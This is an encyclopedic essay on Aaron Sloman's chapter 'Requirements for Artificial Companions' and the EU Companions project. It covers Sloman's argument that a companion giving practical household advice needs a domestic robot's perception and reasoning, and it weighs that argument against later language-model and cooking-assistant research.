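# Aaron Sloman's "Requirements for Artificial Companions: It's harder than you think"

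## Sloman's chapter and the project it answered

*Requirements for Artificial Companions* (2010) is a book chapter by the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman about artificial companions, which are programs or robots meant to get to know one person over a long time and talk with or help them. Sloman held that a companion able to give practical advice will sometimes need the sight, knowledge, reasoning and planning of a helpful domestic robot, even if it has no body, only a camera, a microphone and a screen. Building such a companion without arbitrary restrictions would therefore require solving many problems that were beyond the AI of the time.

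Sloman came to AI from philosophy. He was born in 1936 in what is now Zimbabwe, and took his doctorate at Oxford in 1962 with a defence of Kant's view that mathematical knowledge neither comes from experience nor follows from definitions alone. He was teaching philosophy at the University of Sussex in 1969 when the vision researcher Max Clowes introduced him to AI, and he soon came to think that philosophers could make progress in understanding the mind by building working fragments of one. He moved to the University of Birmingham in 1991. In much of his work he asks what design a thing would need in order to do what people and other animals do. While he was writing about companions, he was also the philosopher on a robotics team whose distant goals included a household robot. His job was to set out what such a robot would have to understand about its three-dimensional surroundings, and how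 far AI was from supplying that understanding. He was therefore already thinking about the domestic robot that the chapter uses as its yardstick.

### The Companions project

Sloman was addressing people who had started from conversation. The European Commission funded their project, Companions, from November 2006 to October 2010, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Companions* page. Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield who specialised in getting computers to process human language, directed it. In the first *Companions Project Newsletter*, Wilks (2008) gave the budget as €12.88 million. The consortium had 14 partners across Europe and the United States, according to the institute's description of Wilks's 2010 collection *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*, which contains Sloman's chapter.

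They wanted to build an agent that would stay with its user for years, learn the user's preferences and wishes, and communicate mainly by speech. Its physical form hardly mattered. In the newsletter, Wilks suggested a head on a screen, a mobile phone, or something easy to carry, like a handbag. He particularly wanted it to help people reminisce. People were accumulating digital photographs, messages and videos, and a companion would talk these over with them and turn them into a life story for them and their heirs. He still had this use in mind a decade later, when he observed in a lecture at Gresham College (2018) that many old people spend much of the day sorting and looking over photographs.

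The project's first two demonstrators used the same character, a commercial plastic rabbit called Nabaztag that could move its ears, flash colours and speak. At the University of Tampere, the physical rabbit became a Health and Fitness Companion that asked its user when he woke up, what he ate before work, and whether he took milk or sugar in his coffee. At Sheffield, an on-screen version of the rabbit became the Senior Companion, which talked with its user about personal photographs. In a third set-up, PhotoPal, a hidden human played the part of the machine because, according to the newsletter, open and natural talk about photographs was not yet technically possible.

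The machine's knowledge came partly from the user and partly from the web. Wilks (2010) reported in *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?*, a paper for a workshop in Uppsala that July, that the Senior Companion used Facebook to find out who its user's friends were. If the user mentioned Paris, a companion could fetch a few facts from Wikipedia and ask whether the user had seen the Eiffel Tower. Wilks acknowledged that this trick gave "a plausible illusion of general knowledge".

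The illusion may well be enough for reminiscence, since a user who hears a slightly off question about Paris loses nothing and will probably go on talking. But the project's ambitions already went beyond reminiscence. The Tampere group planned to add cooking and physical exercise to its rabbit, including advice for users while they jogged. TeliaSonera, one of the industrial partners, was working on a dialogue system that broke a problem down into subtasks and single actions, and had piloted it on telephone support for broadband customers. Mistakes in this kind of advice matter more than mistakes in small talk about Paris, because users will act on the advice.

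### Wilks's definition

In the Uppsala paper Wilks marked companions off from two older kinds of program. One was the dialogue system that does a single job, such as booking train or plane tickets. The other was the line of chatbots descending from ELIZA and PARRY, early programs that kept up a conversation with essentially no memory or knowledge. He then gave five features that he thought distinguished a companion:

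1. It has no overriding task and its conversation never has to end, though it may carry out tasks along the way.
2. It can keep up a conversation over a long period, ideally the whole lifetime of its user.
3. It belongs to one particular person, knows a great deal about that person, and serves their interests.
4. It forms some kind of relationship with the user, where that is appropriate, with an emotional side to it and with both parties able to take the initiative.
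5. It has access to the internet, both for information and as a way of acting in the world, for instance to reserve a restaurant table or call a doctor, and so it need not be a robot.

Sloman could accept the fifth point as far as it goes. His thesis is explicitly about companions that are not robots. Wilks was asking what a companion must be able to do, and for that a telephone and a web connection go a long way. Sloman was asking what it must be able to understand, which is a different matter once the hands doing the work belong to the user. The third feature is the one that lets his question in. A program that serves the interests of an elderly person living alone can expect, sooner or later, to hear a question about how to get something done around the house. (Sloman also warned against lightly calling that person the companion's "owner", as people in the project habitually did, without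 asking who really owns it.)

### From position paper to chapter

Sloman's text began as a position paper for "Artificial Companions in Society", a workshop that Wilks organised at the Oxford Internet Institute on 26 October 2007. It was then titled "Requirements for Digital Companions: It's harder than you think". Other papers included David Levy's "Falling in Love with a Companion" and Joanna Bryson's "Robots Should be Slaves". Before the workshop, Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relations with technology at MIT, gave a lecture on what kinds of relationship with a machine are appropriate.

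A summary of the forum followed, also called *Close engagements with artificial companions*. It stipulates that the companion should make no technical demands on its user. This matters for Sloman's case because the machine must then handle any difficulty in a request, and can't ask an old man to describe his kitchen in terms that suit a database.

The book came out in March 2010. Sloman had changed "Digital" to "Artificial" in his title and kept the subtitle. His chapter, in the part of the book on design, fills pages 179 to 200, which is long for this collection; Stephen Pulman's *Conditions for Companionhood* (2010) is six pages. Levy still called his contribution, *Falling in love with a Companion*, a position paper.

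The "you" in Sloman's subtitle could refer to any of several forecasters. The description of Wilks's collection calls some form of long-term computer companion a certainty in the coming years. The 2008 newsletter had announced that such agents would exist "in the reasonably near future". Levy was confident that significant numbers of people would fall in love with them in the foreseeable future. These forecasts need not conflict with Sloman's thesis, because they were mostly about attachment and company, and people can fall in love with a program that couldn't help them in the kitchen. Sloman was disputing the narrower claim that a machine good enough to keep people company would be most of the way to one that could look after their practical needs.

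### A book without a common definition

The contributors were probably not all talking about the same thing. Judith Masthoff, who reviewed *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* for *Computational Linguistics* in 2011, found no consensus in it on what a companion should be like, and her survey of the chapters supports this.

Wilks considered conversation the whole point of a companion, but Pulman concluded that a companion does not need it. Wilks also wanted companions to be confidants, and the philosopher Margaret Boden objected strongly on grounds of privacy. Kieron O'Hara thought of a companion less as company than as a representative that would deal with complicated technology for people who dislike it. Will Lowe went further and wondered whether it might be a cooler-headed version of its own user. *Introducing artificial Companions*, by Wilks, dealt only with software, while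 Turkle, Bryson and many others wrote about robots. One of these robots, in the chapter by Alex Taylor and colleagues, resembled a human only in that it fed on organic material. Daniela Romano considered it crucial that a companion read and express emotion, but Boden doubted that it could ever show real empathy, and Wilks preferred the restraint of a Victorian lady's paid companion. Levy saw nothing abnormal in loving one of these machines, whereas Bryson regarded them as servants that people own and can switch off.

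Masthoff owned a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, and learned from the book's afterword that it counted as a companion. If every autonomous program or robot counts, she argued, the term adds nothing to "intelligent agent", and nobody can say what research it would take to build one. She had expected a companion to do more, such as ask about her holidays and family or, in an example she took from Sloman, tell her to scrape up spilled porridge with a spoon. She thought Pulman's conditions were a sensible start. They require a companion to have intentions towards its owner, recognise the owner as an individual, behave predictably, be able to predict the owner's behaviour, and be independent. But she found these vague, and asked how much of a person's behaviour a machine should have to predict, given how badly people predict each other's.

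The term "artificial companion" remained vague after the book was published. In *Defining, Designing and Distinguishing Artificial Companions*, Rogge (2023) noted that researchers still had no common denominator for it, and reviewed 540 papers from two decades of research to look for one. Rogge's proposed definition rests on two characteristics that recurred in the literature. Adaptivity means that the agent responds to its user and the situation, and engagement means that it takes the initiative and approaches the user on an emotional level. An agent with both may become a companion over time, but only in its user's perception. Rogge gives the example of two equally useful home assistants, only one of which its user calls a companion, and attributes the difference to how they communicate.

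That is a reasonable way to study why people grow attached to machines, but it treats usefulness as fixed, and Sloman was worried about usefulness. A machine could fully satisfy Rogge's definition and still give bad advice, about a boiler for example, to a user who is attached to it.

### Entertaining and helping

Masthoff wanted at least a taxonomy of companions, and found the beginnings of one in Sloman's chapter. Sloman distinguished companions meant to entertain from companions meant to help, and subdivided the second kind. She called this a limited starting point, but it is useful because it sorts companions by purpose, regardless of whether they have bodies, feelings or charm.

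Sloman concentrated on helping companions, which are meant to assist and advise, because he thought them the more difficult problem. The abstract of *Requirements for Artificial Companions* indicates why. Some of the people companions are meant to help will need advice about what physical actions to perform, what devices to acquire, and how to use them. To give this advice, a companion needs what Sloman called competences, which are abilities such as seeing, planning or reasoning that apply across many situations. It also needs a suitable ontology, by which he meant the kinds of things, properties and relations that a system can represent and think about.

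Entertainment understandably looked easier, because an entertainer has some choice of subject, while a helper has to deal with the problem the user actually has. If the Senior Companion knew little about a photograph, it could move on to the next one, and it could cover most gaps with a joke or a change of topic. Good company also takes understanding, and a companion that forgets or misreads what its user tells it will soon become tiresome. But a tiresome companion does less harm than one whose bad help leaves the user with a scalded hand.

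Masthoff's review contains an objection to the whole approach, though she did not direct it at Sloman. To keep the term "companion" from becoming too broad, she would have excluded technology assistants and problem solvers because they are close to existing intelligent agents. A helping companion looks a lot like a problem solver. If she is right, Sloman showed how hard it is to build a good household adviser but did not address companions proper.

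The project's own statements make this hard to defend. Wilks wrote in the newsletter that the Senior Companion should "divert, entertain, instruct and help". Peltu and Wilks, in *Summary and discussion of the issues* (2010), the afterword to the book, expected companions to advise and comfort their owners and to perform many other functions, from helping them learn to keeping them fit. Helping was part of the specification from the start, and Sloman took the specification as written.

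Later research also counts against a strict separation, at least among users. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, describe two templates for companionship with AI, one in which people value the connection for its own sake and one in which it serves some further purpose. These are users' motives, whereas Sloman was classifying the purposes of machines, but one machine can meet both. For example, someone who opens a chatbot for company can also ask it how to get the lid off a jar. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 202 people and interviewed 30 heavy users of ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, and Replika, a companion chatbot (one designed for friendship, romance or emotional support). Their subtitle describes the uses of the two kinds of product as overlapping.

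## Why a companion that gives practical advice must understand the physical world

Someone who asks a machine how to get the lid off a jar wants to do something with their own hands, in their own kitchen, and the machine can only talk. Sloman's argument is about requests like this one. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. Some users will need advice about physical actions and devices.
2. To give good advice of this kind, an adviser has to work out what would happen if the user followed it.
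3. Working that out takes much the same sight, concepts, reasoning and planning that a domestic robot would need to do the job itself.
4. So even a companion that is not a robot will, in some circumstances, need a domestic robot's competences.

The abstract of *Requirements for Artificial Companions* contains steps 1 and 4, joined by "because". Steps 2 and 3 are a reconstruction of the reasoning needed to connect them, though Sloman defended claims close to both in his robotics writing of the same years.

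Wilks himself supplied some evidence for step 1. In his Gresham lecture, *Making Information Personal* (2018), he observed that many otherwise intelligent old people cannot work a television control or a mobile phone. He proposed a companion that would operate these devices for them. It would also deal with letters from the council, arrange visits from the nurse and order food, all of which a program with an internet connection can do by itself. But such a program can't open a jar. Wilks also wanted the companion to make sure that old people had taken their pills, which they have to swallow themselves.

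Step 3, that advising takes much the same understanding as doing, is less obvious, because a machine without hands might seem to need much less. Sloman, Wyatt and colleagues (2006) gave a reason to accept it in *Long Term Requirements for Cognitive Robotics*, using the psychologist J. J. Gibson's idea of an affordance. An affordance is something an object or situation lets a particular agent do, such as scraping with a spoon. They added "vicarious affordances", which are affordances for somebody else. For example, an animal guarding its young or cornering its prey has to see what another animal can do.

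Sloman's explanation of how animals might have evolved to perceive vicarious affordances (the actions open to others) starts with grasping. An animal that grips with its mouth always sees the action from roughly the same angle. Once some species had hands that moved independently of the mouth, the same action could look different every time. It then became useful to represent grasping as two surfaces closing on a thing between them, regardless of whose surfaces they were or how the animal sensed them. An animal that does this can apply what it learns from its own grip to anyone else's. If this is right, a companion on a screen is an extreme case, since all the affordances it deals with are vicarious.

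A system can also have skill without understanding. In *Cognitive Systems* (2009), the book of a robotics project Sloman worked on, Christensen, Sloman and colleagues wrote that most AI systems that performed complex tasks had an "insect-like" intelligence. The systems could not explain what they were doing or advise someone else doing a similar task. The book's imaginary household robot, Fido, can do both. When its owner asks why it is leaving the glasses on the table, Fido answers that its movements can be clumsy, so it will put the glasses in the dishwasher after the things that might break them. A companion without arms could give the same answer as advice to a clumsy person. Sloman accordingly does not include motor skill in his list of what a companion needs.

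In his chapter of the book by Christensen and colleagues, Sloman complained that AI researchers, including many working on digital companions for elderly or disabled people, ignored most of the complexity of the physical environment.

### Six competences and some porridge

Sloman lists visual competences, an ontology, representational resources, and competences in reasoning, planning and problem solving. The abstract does not define these, but his writing on robotics indicates what he meant.

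The spilled porridge and spoon that Masthoff took from Sloman can show what each of the six contributes. Suppose that the porridge has landed on the arm of an upholstered chair, and that the chair's owner has propped up a tablet so that the companion can see it. (The chair, the tablet and the mishaps that follow are illustrations and do not come from Sloman.)

Recognising the porridge is a smaller part of seeing it than perceiving its shape and position. In the book by Christensen and colleagues, Sloman wrote that people can pick up, climb over or take apart things they do not recognise, because they see shapes and how the parts are arranged. The companion has to see how thick the lump is, whether it is sitting on the fabric or soaking in, and where the gap beside the cushion is. If it can only label the porridge and the chair, it may well tell the owner to scrape towards the gap.

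Sloman and colleagues illustrated this kind of sight with a dim, noisy photograph of a cup and saucer. Most people can tell from it where a finger and thumb could grip the cup, and how the hand would have to turn as the grip moved around the rim. In 2006, after extensive enquiry, the team knew of no AI vision system that could do the same.

A propped-up camera also misses whatever is behind the chair. Sloman used the term "epistemic affordances" for the features of a situation that help or hinder someone in getting information. For example, moving nearer to a doorway lets you see more of the room. A companion that understood this would ask the owner to tilt the tablet instead of guessing.

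Porridge is also hard to fit into an ontology. Sloman and colleagues pointed out that children at play learn about foods that are solid or liquid and that vary in viscosity and stickiness, and that anyone who wants to use an object has to understand how its material behaves. A companion that knew only about solids and liquids would treat porridge as one or the other, and would tell its owner either to pick it up, which wouldn't work, or to mop it, which would spread it.

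The companion also needs representational resources, which are formats that can hold the relevant facts. In the book by Christensen and colleagues, Sloman gives the example of a robot with a procedure for fetching chairs until everyone has one. The robot will get the chairs, but it cannot describe or think about what it is doing unless it can also represent something like "every person has a chair". He made a similar point about the words "possible" and "impossible", which a system needs in order to express affordances. A spoon can lift porridge even while it is lying in a drawer. A companion that could record only what is actually happening could describe the mess on the chair but could not suggest using the spoon.

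The companion must reason from these facts to a prediction. Sloman thought that a child or an animal can discover useful affordances by working out the consequences of combining physical processes before they happen, although psychologists often assume that this takes trial and error or learning from others. For example, people can work out without trying it that if two rigid gear wheels mesh and one turns, the other must turn the opposite way. Sloman and colleagues noted that people can even imagine what would happen if they built a wall out of packs of butter. This ability matters especially to an adviser, because the user bears the consequences of any trial and error. To advise on the porridge, the companion has to work out that a rigid edge will push the lump along and lift it, while a cloth will bend and press it into the weave. Otherwise, it might recommend the cloth because cloths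 are used for cleaning.

Reasoning, planning and problem solving overlap, and the exact boundaries between them matter little. Planning mainly adds order. The owner should fetch a bowl before he starts scraping, and use the damp cloth last. If the companion gave him the right steps in the wrong order, he could end up holding a full spoon with nowhere to empty it.

When the plan fails, for instance because the porridge has dried or every spoon is in the dishwasher, the companion has to solve a new problem. Sloman and colleagues draw on John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who pointed out that everyday problems have no fixed list of relevant facts and no fixed set of answers. A creative person can keep producing solutions that are correct but terrible, such as measuring the height of a building by jumping off it with a stopwatch. The companion has to think of substitutes for the spoon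 and see what is wrong with most of them. A bread knife, for example, would get the porridge off the chair but would be a bad choice.

Spilled porridge may be too easy an example, since a designer could foresee the spill and write the answer in advance. The dried porridge and the missing spoon are more typical of the problems a companion faces, because such details soon combine in more ways than anyone could foresee.

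### "The mug I used yesterday"

A companion may need sight and memory just to understand a request, before it can look for an answer. Masthoff thought it odd that a book in a series on natural language processing said so little about language. One of the two exceptions she found was Sloman's remark that more work was needed on referring expressions. These are phrases that pick out a particular thing, such as "the mug I used yesterday".

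The companion can learn from grammar and a dictionary only that this phrase refers to a mug the speaker used the day before. To know which mug, it must have seen the speaker with the mug, have kept some record of the event, and be able to recognise the mug today, even if it has been washed and put on a different shelf. The companion also has to decide what counts as using a mug. If the speaker drank from one mug and took a pen out of another, he probably means the one he drank from.

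*Referring to the recently seen* (2019) examines the memory needed to handle such phrases. It compares a design that stores separate episodes with one that keeps a single model of the situation and updates it as things change, and concludes that dialogue about a shared scene needs a blend of the two. The mug example seems to support this, since a companion would use a stored episode to recall yesterday's breakfast and the updated model to tell where the mug is now.

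The Explorer, a mobile robot that Christensen and colleagues describe, shows how far robots were from this at the time. It could interpret "Bob's office" by querying a database for an office whose owner was a person called Bob. Told to find "the Borland book", it looked up where books usually are, drove to the library, searched with its camera until it found the book, and came back to report the location. It had no arm and could offer only information, so it is a fair stand-in for a companion that gives advice. The team chose a book because the robot could locate only objects with prominent surface texture, which rules out a plain mug. The robot also could not tell people apart. It decided whether it had met someone before by checking whether they were standing in roughly the same place, so it would have had trouble working out who "I" referred to.

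Sloman came to think that the difficulty extended to ordinary words. His colleagues had dealt with instructions such as putting a pen to the left of a book by calculating the most probable spot from earlier placings. He argued that the right spot depends on what the person wants the pen for and what else is on the table. Similarly, how many stones make a "heap" depends on whether the heap has to hold down a tarpaulin in a strong wind or let someone see over a wall. He concluded that understanding a sentence can involve reasoning, memory and sight from the start. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to build the conversational part of a companion first and add knowledge of the household later, because much of what people say at home is about the household.

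### Floridi's optimism and Wilks's dogs

The philosopher Luciano Floridi was more optimistic about companions than Sloman. In his chapter of Wilks's collection, he wrote that the technology was already largely available and that it was only a matter of time before companions became commodities. He admitted that the difficulties were formidable, but he thought people understood them rather well and could see how to get from the theoretical problems to technical solutions. He then turned to the philosophical questions that interested him.

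Sloman did not dispute "when rather than whether". His abstract says only that the problems were beyond the AI of the time, and he and his colleagues treated human abilities as proof that machines with such abilities are possible. He disagreed with Floridi about how well the difficulties were understood. In his experience most researchers did not notice how complex the requirements were, and his own team found the gap between existing robots and Fido even wider than it had expected. Sloman's view is better supported here, because he had spent four years on a project that was trying to build the parts, while Floridi was only leading up to another subject. But Floridi may have had a less demanding machine in mind, and his remark is plausible for a companion that chats and remembers birthdays.

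In the Gresham lecture, Wilks offered dogs as a counterexample, saying that they make excellent companions and "know nothing". But he immediately added that it is hard to keep up a long relationship with a conversational partner who has little knowledge and no memory. He also cited McCarthy's view that the real challenge for AI was common sense, such as knowing that dropped things fall and that a finger will go into water but not into a table, which is very close to Sloman's position. Wilks was less sure what it would take to meet this challenge, because machine learning had recently done so well at speech recognition and translation using methods that people evidently do not use.

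The remark about dogs applies to companionship but has little bearing on practical help. It also underrates dogs, since in Sloman's view many animals have much of the old, wordless understanding of objects and space that he wanted machines to have. A guide dog is useful because it knows about kerbs and traffic, even though it can't hold a conversation.

### What counts as an arbitrary restriction

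A more serious worry concerns Sloman's claim in the abstract that building a companion "without arbitrary restrictions" would mean solving the robot's problems. If every restriction is arbitrary, the claim is trivially true, because a companion that has to help with everything will need to understand everything. The argument has force only if some restrictions are reasonable and a companion with those restrictions would still need a robot's understanding.

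Some restrictions look reasonable. O'Hara's companion, which acts for people who dislike technology, handles bills and bookings but can't help with making porridge. Those limits follow from its job, and a user can learn them quickly. But if a companion gives cooking advice and can't cope with a pan its designers didn't anticipate, the limit falls within a single activity, and the user can't know where it lies until the advice goes wrong. This suggests a workable test, though not one Sloman gives, that a restriction is arbitrary if the user can't tell in advance which questions the companion can't handle.

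By this test, the argument does not apply to O'Hara's companion, at least until its user has to find a meter to enter a reading on a form. It applies to the companion Wilks wanted because that companion has no overriding task from which a user could tell which questions to avoid. Sloman is therefore fair in applying the phrase to the machine that the Companions project wanted to build.

A companion could also say when it doesn't know, which would prevent a good deal of harm. But it would have to recognise that a question was beyond it, and Sloman counted noticing one's own lack of information among the more advanced competences. A companion that declined every practical question would be safe enough, but it would not be a helping companion.

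The qualification "in some circumstances" also limits the conclusion. Sloman shows that some requests will call for a robot's understanding, but not how many. If such requests are rare, a companion without that understanding might still be well worth having, provided its mistakes are mild.

The argument is most open to objection at step 2, the claim that a good adviser has to work out what would happen. A cookery book gives sound practical advice without doing this, because its author worked out beforehand what would happen in kitchens in general and relies on readers to notice when their own kitchen is different.

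## Whether systems trained on data can give sound practical advice

Some of the people who would most want a helping companion can no longer reliably adapt a recipe to their own kitchen, so the companion would have to do it for them.

The nearest thing to a cookery book in software is a set of canned responses that a designer has written for foreseen situations. These go wrong when they depend on single words. Wilks recalled chatbots that congratulated people on the death of a relative, and he blamed this on programs that consider only the emotional charge of a word. Such a program would treat "I have found a cure for cancer" as bad news because it contains the word "cancer". A designer can add a rule about cures, but it will produce the wrong response when somebody types that the cure has failed.

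Writing more answers is of limited help because even a simple task can vary in so many ways. Suppose that ten details of a kitchen task can each take three values. For example, the spill may be wet, sticky or dry, and the spoon may be metal, wooden or missing. That makes 59,049 possible situations. Most details won't matter most of the time, so one good answer may cover thousands of cases, but somebody has to know which details to ignore. People are also more likely to ask for help when something unusual happens. A woman who has made porridge for sixty years doesn't need the recipe, but she does need help when something odd has happened to the pan, which the designer probably didn't anticipate.

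In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) discussed "alarm" mechanisms, fast parts of a mind that detect an emergency and interrupt whatever else is going on. He concluded that they should be trainable, because neither evolution nor human designers can anticipate everything, so he did not object to training itself. But he expected fast pattern matching to raise false alarms and miss real ones, and he wanted a further layer to decide when an alarm may interrupt. He also described a supervising module that could detect when none of a system's existing routines suited a task, and then make a new one by editing an old one or by planning. A companion with canned responses and no such module cannot detect when none of those responses fits.

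### Hume, Kant and a pair of gears

Large language models learn from enormous collections of text, so they don't depend on a designer's list. Any objection Sloman has to them must start from what he thought could be learned from statistics. In the slides for a 2007 talk, *Evolution of two ways of understanding causation*, he distinguished two ways of understanding causes. Humean understanding, named after David Hume, is probabilistic and based on evidence, while Kantian understanding is deterministic and based on structure. He wrote that most theories of causation in philosophy, psychology and AI were Humean, and gave the example of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables linked by probabilities.

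An example from Sloman's robotics writing, a pair of meshed gear wheels, illustrates the difference between predicting from past cases and understanding why something happens. Someone who has watched a thousand such pairs can predict that the next pair will turn in opposite directions. Seeing how the teeth push on each other lets a person know that a rigid pair has to turn this way, and also work out what a third wheel would do, or a wheel with half its teeth missing.

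Sloman thought structural understanding allowed more creativity, because it lets its owner combine different kinds of knowledge to deal with a new problem. The knowledge can be combined because the things it describes share the same space. For example, a person who knows that saucepan handles stick out and that drawers slide forward can see that a particular drawer, if opened now, will catch a handle, even if they have never met that combination before. If Sloman was right, a system that has learned only statistical regularities should do well on familiar problems and worse when familiar things are combined in an unfamiliar way.

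This applies Sloman's distinction to machines he wasn't discussing. In 2007 he was criticizing the statistical AI of the time, when no program could hold a general conversation about saucepans. Masthoff described the approach of Sloman's companions chapter as "more traditional AI", which usually means explicit representations and step-by-step reasoning.

By 2018 the successes of machine learning had left Wilks unsure what a machine would need in order to have common sense. He thought a programmer could write some of it down as logical rules, such as that sisters share parents, but that much of it could not be written that way. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had concluded from this in the 1960s that a plausible AI would have to learn as people do, by growing up. Wilks replied that "the jury is still out". He was answering Dreyfus, but his reply applies equally well against Sloman's distinction,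 because if a machine can pick up unwritten knowledge from data, it may not matter that people acquire it differently.

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn criticised connectionism, the study of learning in networks of simple units, for treating learning as "basically a sort of statistical modeling", which they saw as a serious limitation. *The New Associationism* (2026) argues that the achievements of language models have since shown this sort of modelling to be very powerful. It also distinguishes statistical learning from pre-programmed responses to specific input, so it is a mistake to dismiss a modern chatbot as a large stock of canned responses. But it accepts that people can still debate how well deep learning captures the systematic and compositional side of thought, which is the ability to understand known parts in a new arrangement. Sloman's drawer and saucepan problem is part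 of that debate.

### Six omelettes

Masthoff complained that the 2010 collection contained hardly any studies of people using companions. *Towards a Proactive Cooking Companion for the Elderly* (Esteve, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2026) reports one close to Sloman's case. Researchers from the appliance maker Electrolux, the firm Nagoon and KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden wanted a voice assistant that would guide older people through a recipe and keep them company while they cooked.

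Such an assistant has to know when the cook has finished a step. The team recorded 45 cooking scenes from five camera angles and tested whether two vision-language models, which are AI models trained on images and text, could tell. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than LLaVA, an openly available research model, but both too often reported that a step was complete when it wasn't. An assistant that makes this mistake will tell its user to pour in the eggs while the butter is still solid. The judgement is harder than recognising an action such as chopping, since whether the mushrooms are chopped enough depends on what they are for. (Sloman had made the same observation about how many stones make a heap.)

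The team decided that the technology was not ready for live use and replaced it with a hidden human operator, as the Companions project had done with PhotoPal. The operator watched the kitchen on video and chose what the assistant would say from a set of recorded sentences, never using the option to type a new one. Six people aged 63 to 66, five of whom lived alone, each made a mushroom omelette in a laboratory kitchen. Three heard only instructions, and the other three also heard encouragement and facts about food.

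The canned responses did rather well in this test, though conditions were unusually favourable, with a human to do the seeing and choosing. Everybody followed the instructions, and the omelettes looked much alike. One participant called the assistant "Wonderful... Better than a cookbook". She liked being told what "medium heat" meant on a hob she didn't know. When a designer knows the dish and the kitchen, prepared answers can evidently give an experienced cook a lot of help, which counts against any suggestion that useful help always needs fresh reasoning.

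One man had a worse time. The child lock on the induction hob came on, he exclaimed that the stove had gone crazy, and a researcher had to step in. He had also chopped the oyster mushrooms with the button mushrooms before the assistant told him to grate the oyster mushrooms. He said repeatedly that he couldn't see any, and the assistant then told him interesting facts about them.

A friend standing in the kitchen would have told the man that the mushrooms were already in the pile and that it didn't matter. To say this, the friend has to keep track of both where the mushrooms are and where the man thinks they are. Sloman called this ability "meta-semantic competence", and his example was someone who can describe a neighbour's belief in garden fairies without sharing it. The human operator surely had this competence but could not express it through the recorded sentences.

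Six people and one dish are too few to establish how often such things happen. The participants rated themselves average to skilled cooks, and they were 63 to 66 years old, younger than many of the people companions are supposed to help. A frailer or less confident group would probably have had more trouble.

### Problems described and problems seen

A language model would not have been limited to the recorded sentences. Esteve and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chan and colleagues of a cooking assistant based on a language model. The study's title includes the question of how to dry lettuce without a spinner, which is the same sort of problem as dealing with spilled porridge without a spoon. Any current chatbot will suggest a clean towel, although its developers did not write that answer in advance.

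Events have gone against Sloman on this point. His view of language suggested it was unwise to start by building a system that could talk and hope that household knowledge would follow. The companies that built chatbots did roughly that, and their systems learned a great deal of household knowledge along with language, because people have written so much of it down.

Advice of this kind still depends on the user describing the situation correctly. The person with the wet lettuce has already noticed the problem, seen that the spinner is missing, and put both facts into words. The man with the omelette could not have done the same, and would have typed that he had no oyster mushrooms. A chatbot might sensibly have told him to leave them out or use more of the others, which would be good advice for the kitchen he described but slightly wrong for his actual kitchen. The mistake hardly matters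 with mushrooms, but it would matter more if he had misdescribed which of two bottles he had just poured into a bucket.

The result from the cooking scenes is important because it comes closer to Sloman's requirement than any typed conversation: the models had to judge the state of a real task by looking. But it would be a mistake to rely on it too heavily, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model of 2025, and Google has since released much stronger ones. A newer model may well do better on the same 45 scenes.

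Researchers also have standard tests of physical reasoning for machines. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on intuitive physics (people's everyday sense of how things fall, slide and ooze) lists Physion, IntPhys, PHYRE and CLEVRER among the useful ones, all of which use computer-generated scenes. A high score would be good evidence that a system can predict what objects will do, which is part of what an adviser needs. It wouldn't show that the system could tell a locked hob from a broken one, or think of asking the user to check.

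Someone deciding whether to leave a parent alone with an artificial companion would also want to know what kind of question it gets wrong, which they can't learn from an average score of, say, 90%. In *Dialectical language model evaluation*, Cohn and Hernández-Orallo (2023) questioned language models to find failures in their common-sense spatial reasoning, instead of producing an overall score. The models they tested are long out of date, but the method is suited to testing companions.

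### Whether the means matter

A model might give good practical advice without producing it in the way Sloman had in mind. How much that matters depends on which of his texts one reads. The abstract of *Requirements for Artificial Companions* lists the competences a companion needs but includes little about how to build them. By that standard, a network that can foresee the drawer hitting the saucepan has the competence, however it acquired it. Sloman's slides on causation set a stricter standard, because they treat handling new problems as dependent on a structural kind of understanding. If a purely statistical learner turned out to handle new problems as well as people do, that would refute the slides' position, though the abstract could still be right.

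This question would be easier to settle if researchers knew how people predict how physical objects will behave, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is no strong consensus. Some think people run a mental simulation, much like the software that moves objects in a computer game. Others think people use rules of thumb. To judge whether a tower of blocks is steady, a person might imagine it repeatedly and find that it usually collapses, or might apply the rule "If it's tall, it'll fall." Several researchers now think people do both, depending on the situation.

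Neither account is a comfortable fit for Sloman. The rule of thumb is just the sort of shallow regularity he thought insufficient. The simulation is closer to what he wanted, since each run follows the structure of the tower, but the verdict is a count of how the runs came out, and so a probability. People also make mistakes that a reliable grasp of structure ought to prevent. Shown a drawing of a ball leaving a spiral tube, many of them, including physics students, say that it will keep curving. (Mistakes of this sort largely disappear when people watch realistic moving scenes.)

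A companion that relied partly on rules of thumb might be doing what its user does. The rule about towers gives the wrong answer for a tall stack with a very wide base, but simulation probably wouldn't. A user would notice the difference between the two methods mainly in unusual cases like this.

### Errors and trust

One reason to expect trained systems to fail on unusual cases is that they can score well on average without getting those cases right. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) contrasts statistical learning, which aims at good average performance over some range of problems, with exact learning, which requires a correct answer to every problem. Suppose that one household question in a thousand involves an odd combination of circumstances. A model that gets all of those wrong and everything else right will score 99.9%, so training that rewards average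 performance has little left to correct. But people with those unusual questions will get bad advice every time, and it will be written as fluently as the good advice.

György and colleagues at Google DeepMind blamed the statistical approach for the failure of even the most advanced models on easy deductive problems. That criticism quickly became outdated, as models now solve open problems in mathematics, many with proofs that a computer can check. But these results are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so a model can go wrong many times and still deliver an exact result. In a kitchen, only the user can check a model's advice, by trying it.

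The errors in the cooking scenes don't clearly fit this pattern, because the models misjudged whether ordinary steps in ordinary cooking were finished. That supports Sloman's insistence on sight more than his doubts about statistical understanding. The facts about the missing mushrooms are a clearer case of failure in an unforeseen situation, but they came from a script and a human operator, so they aren't evidence against machine learning.

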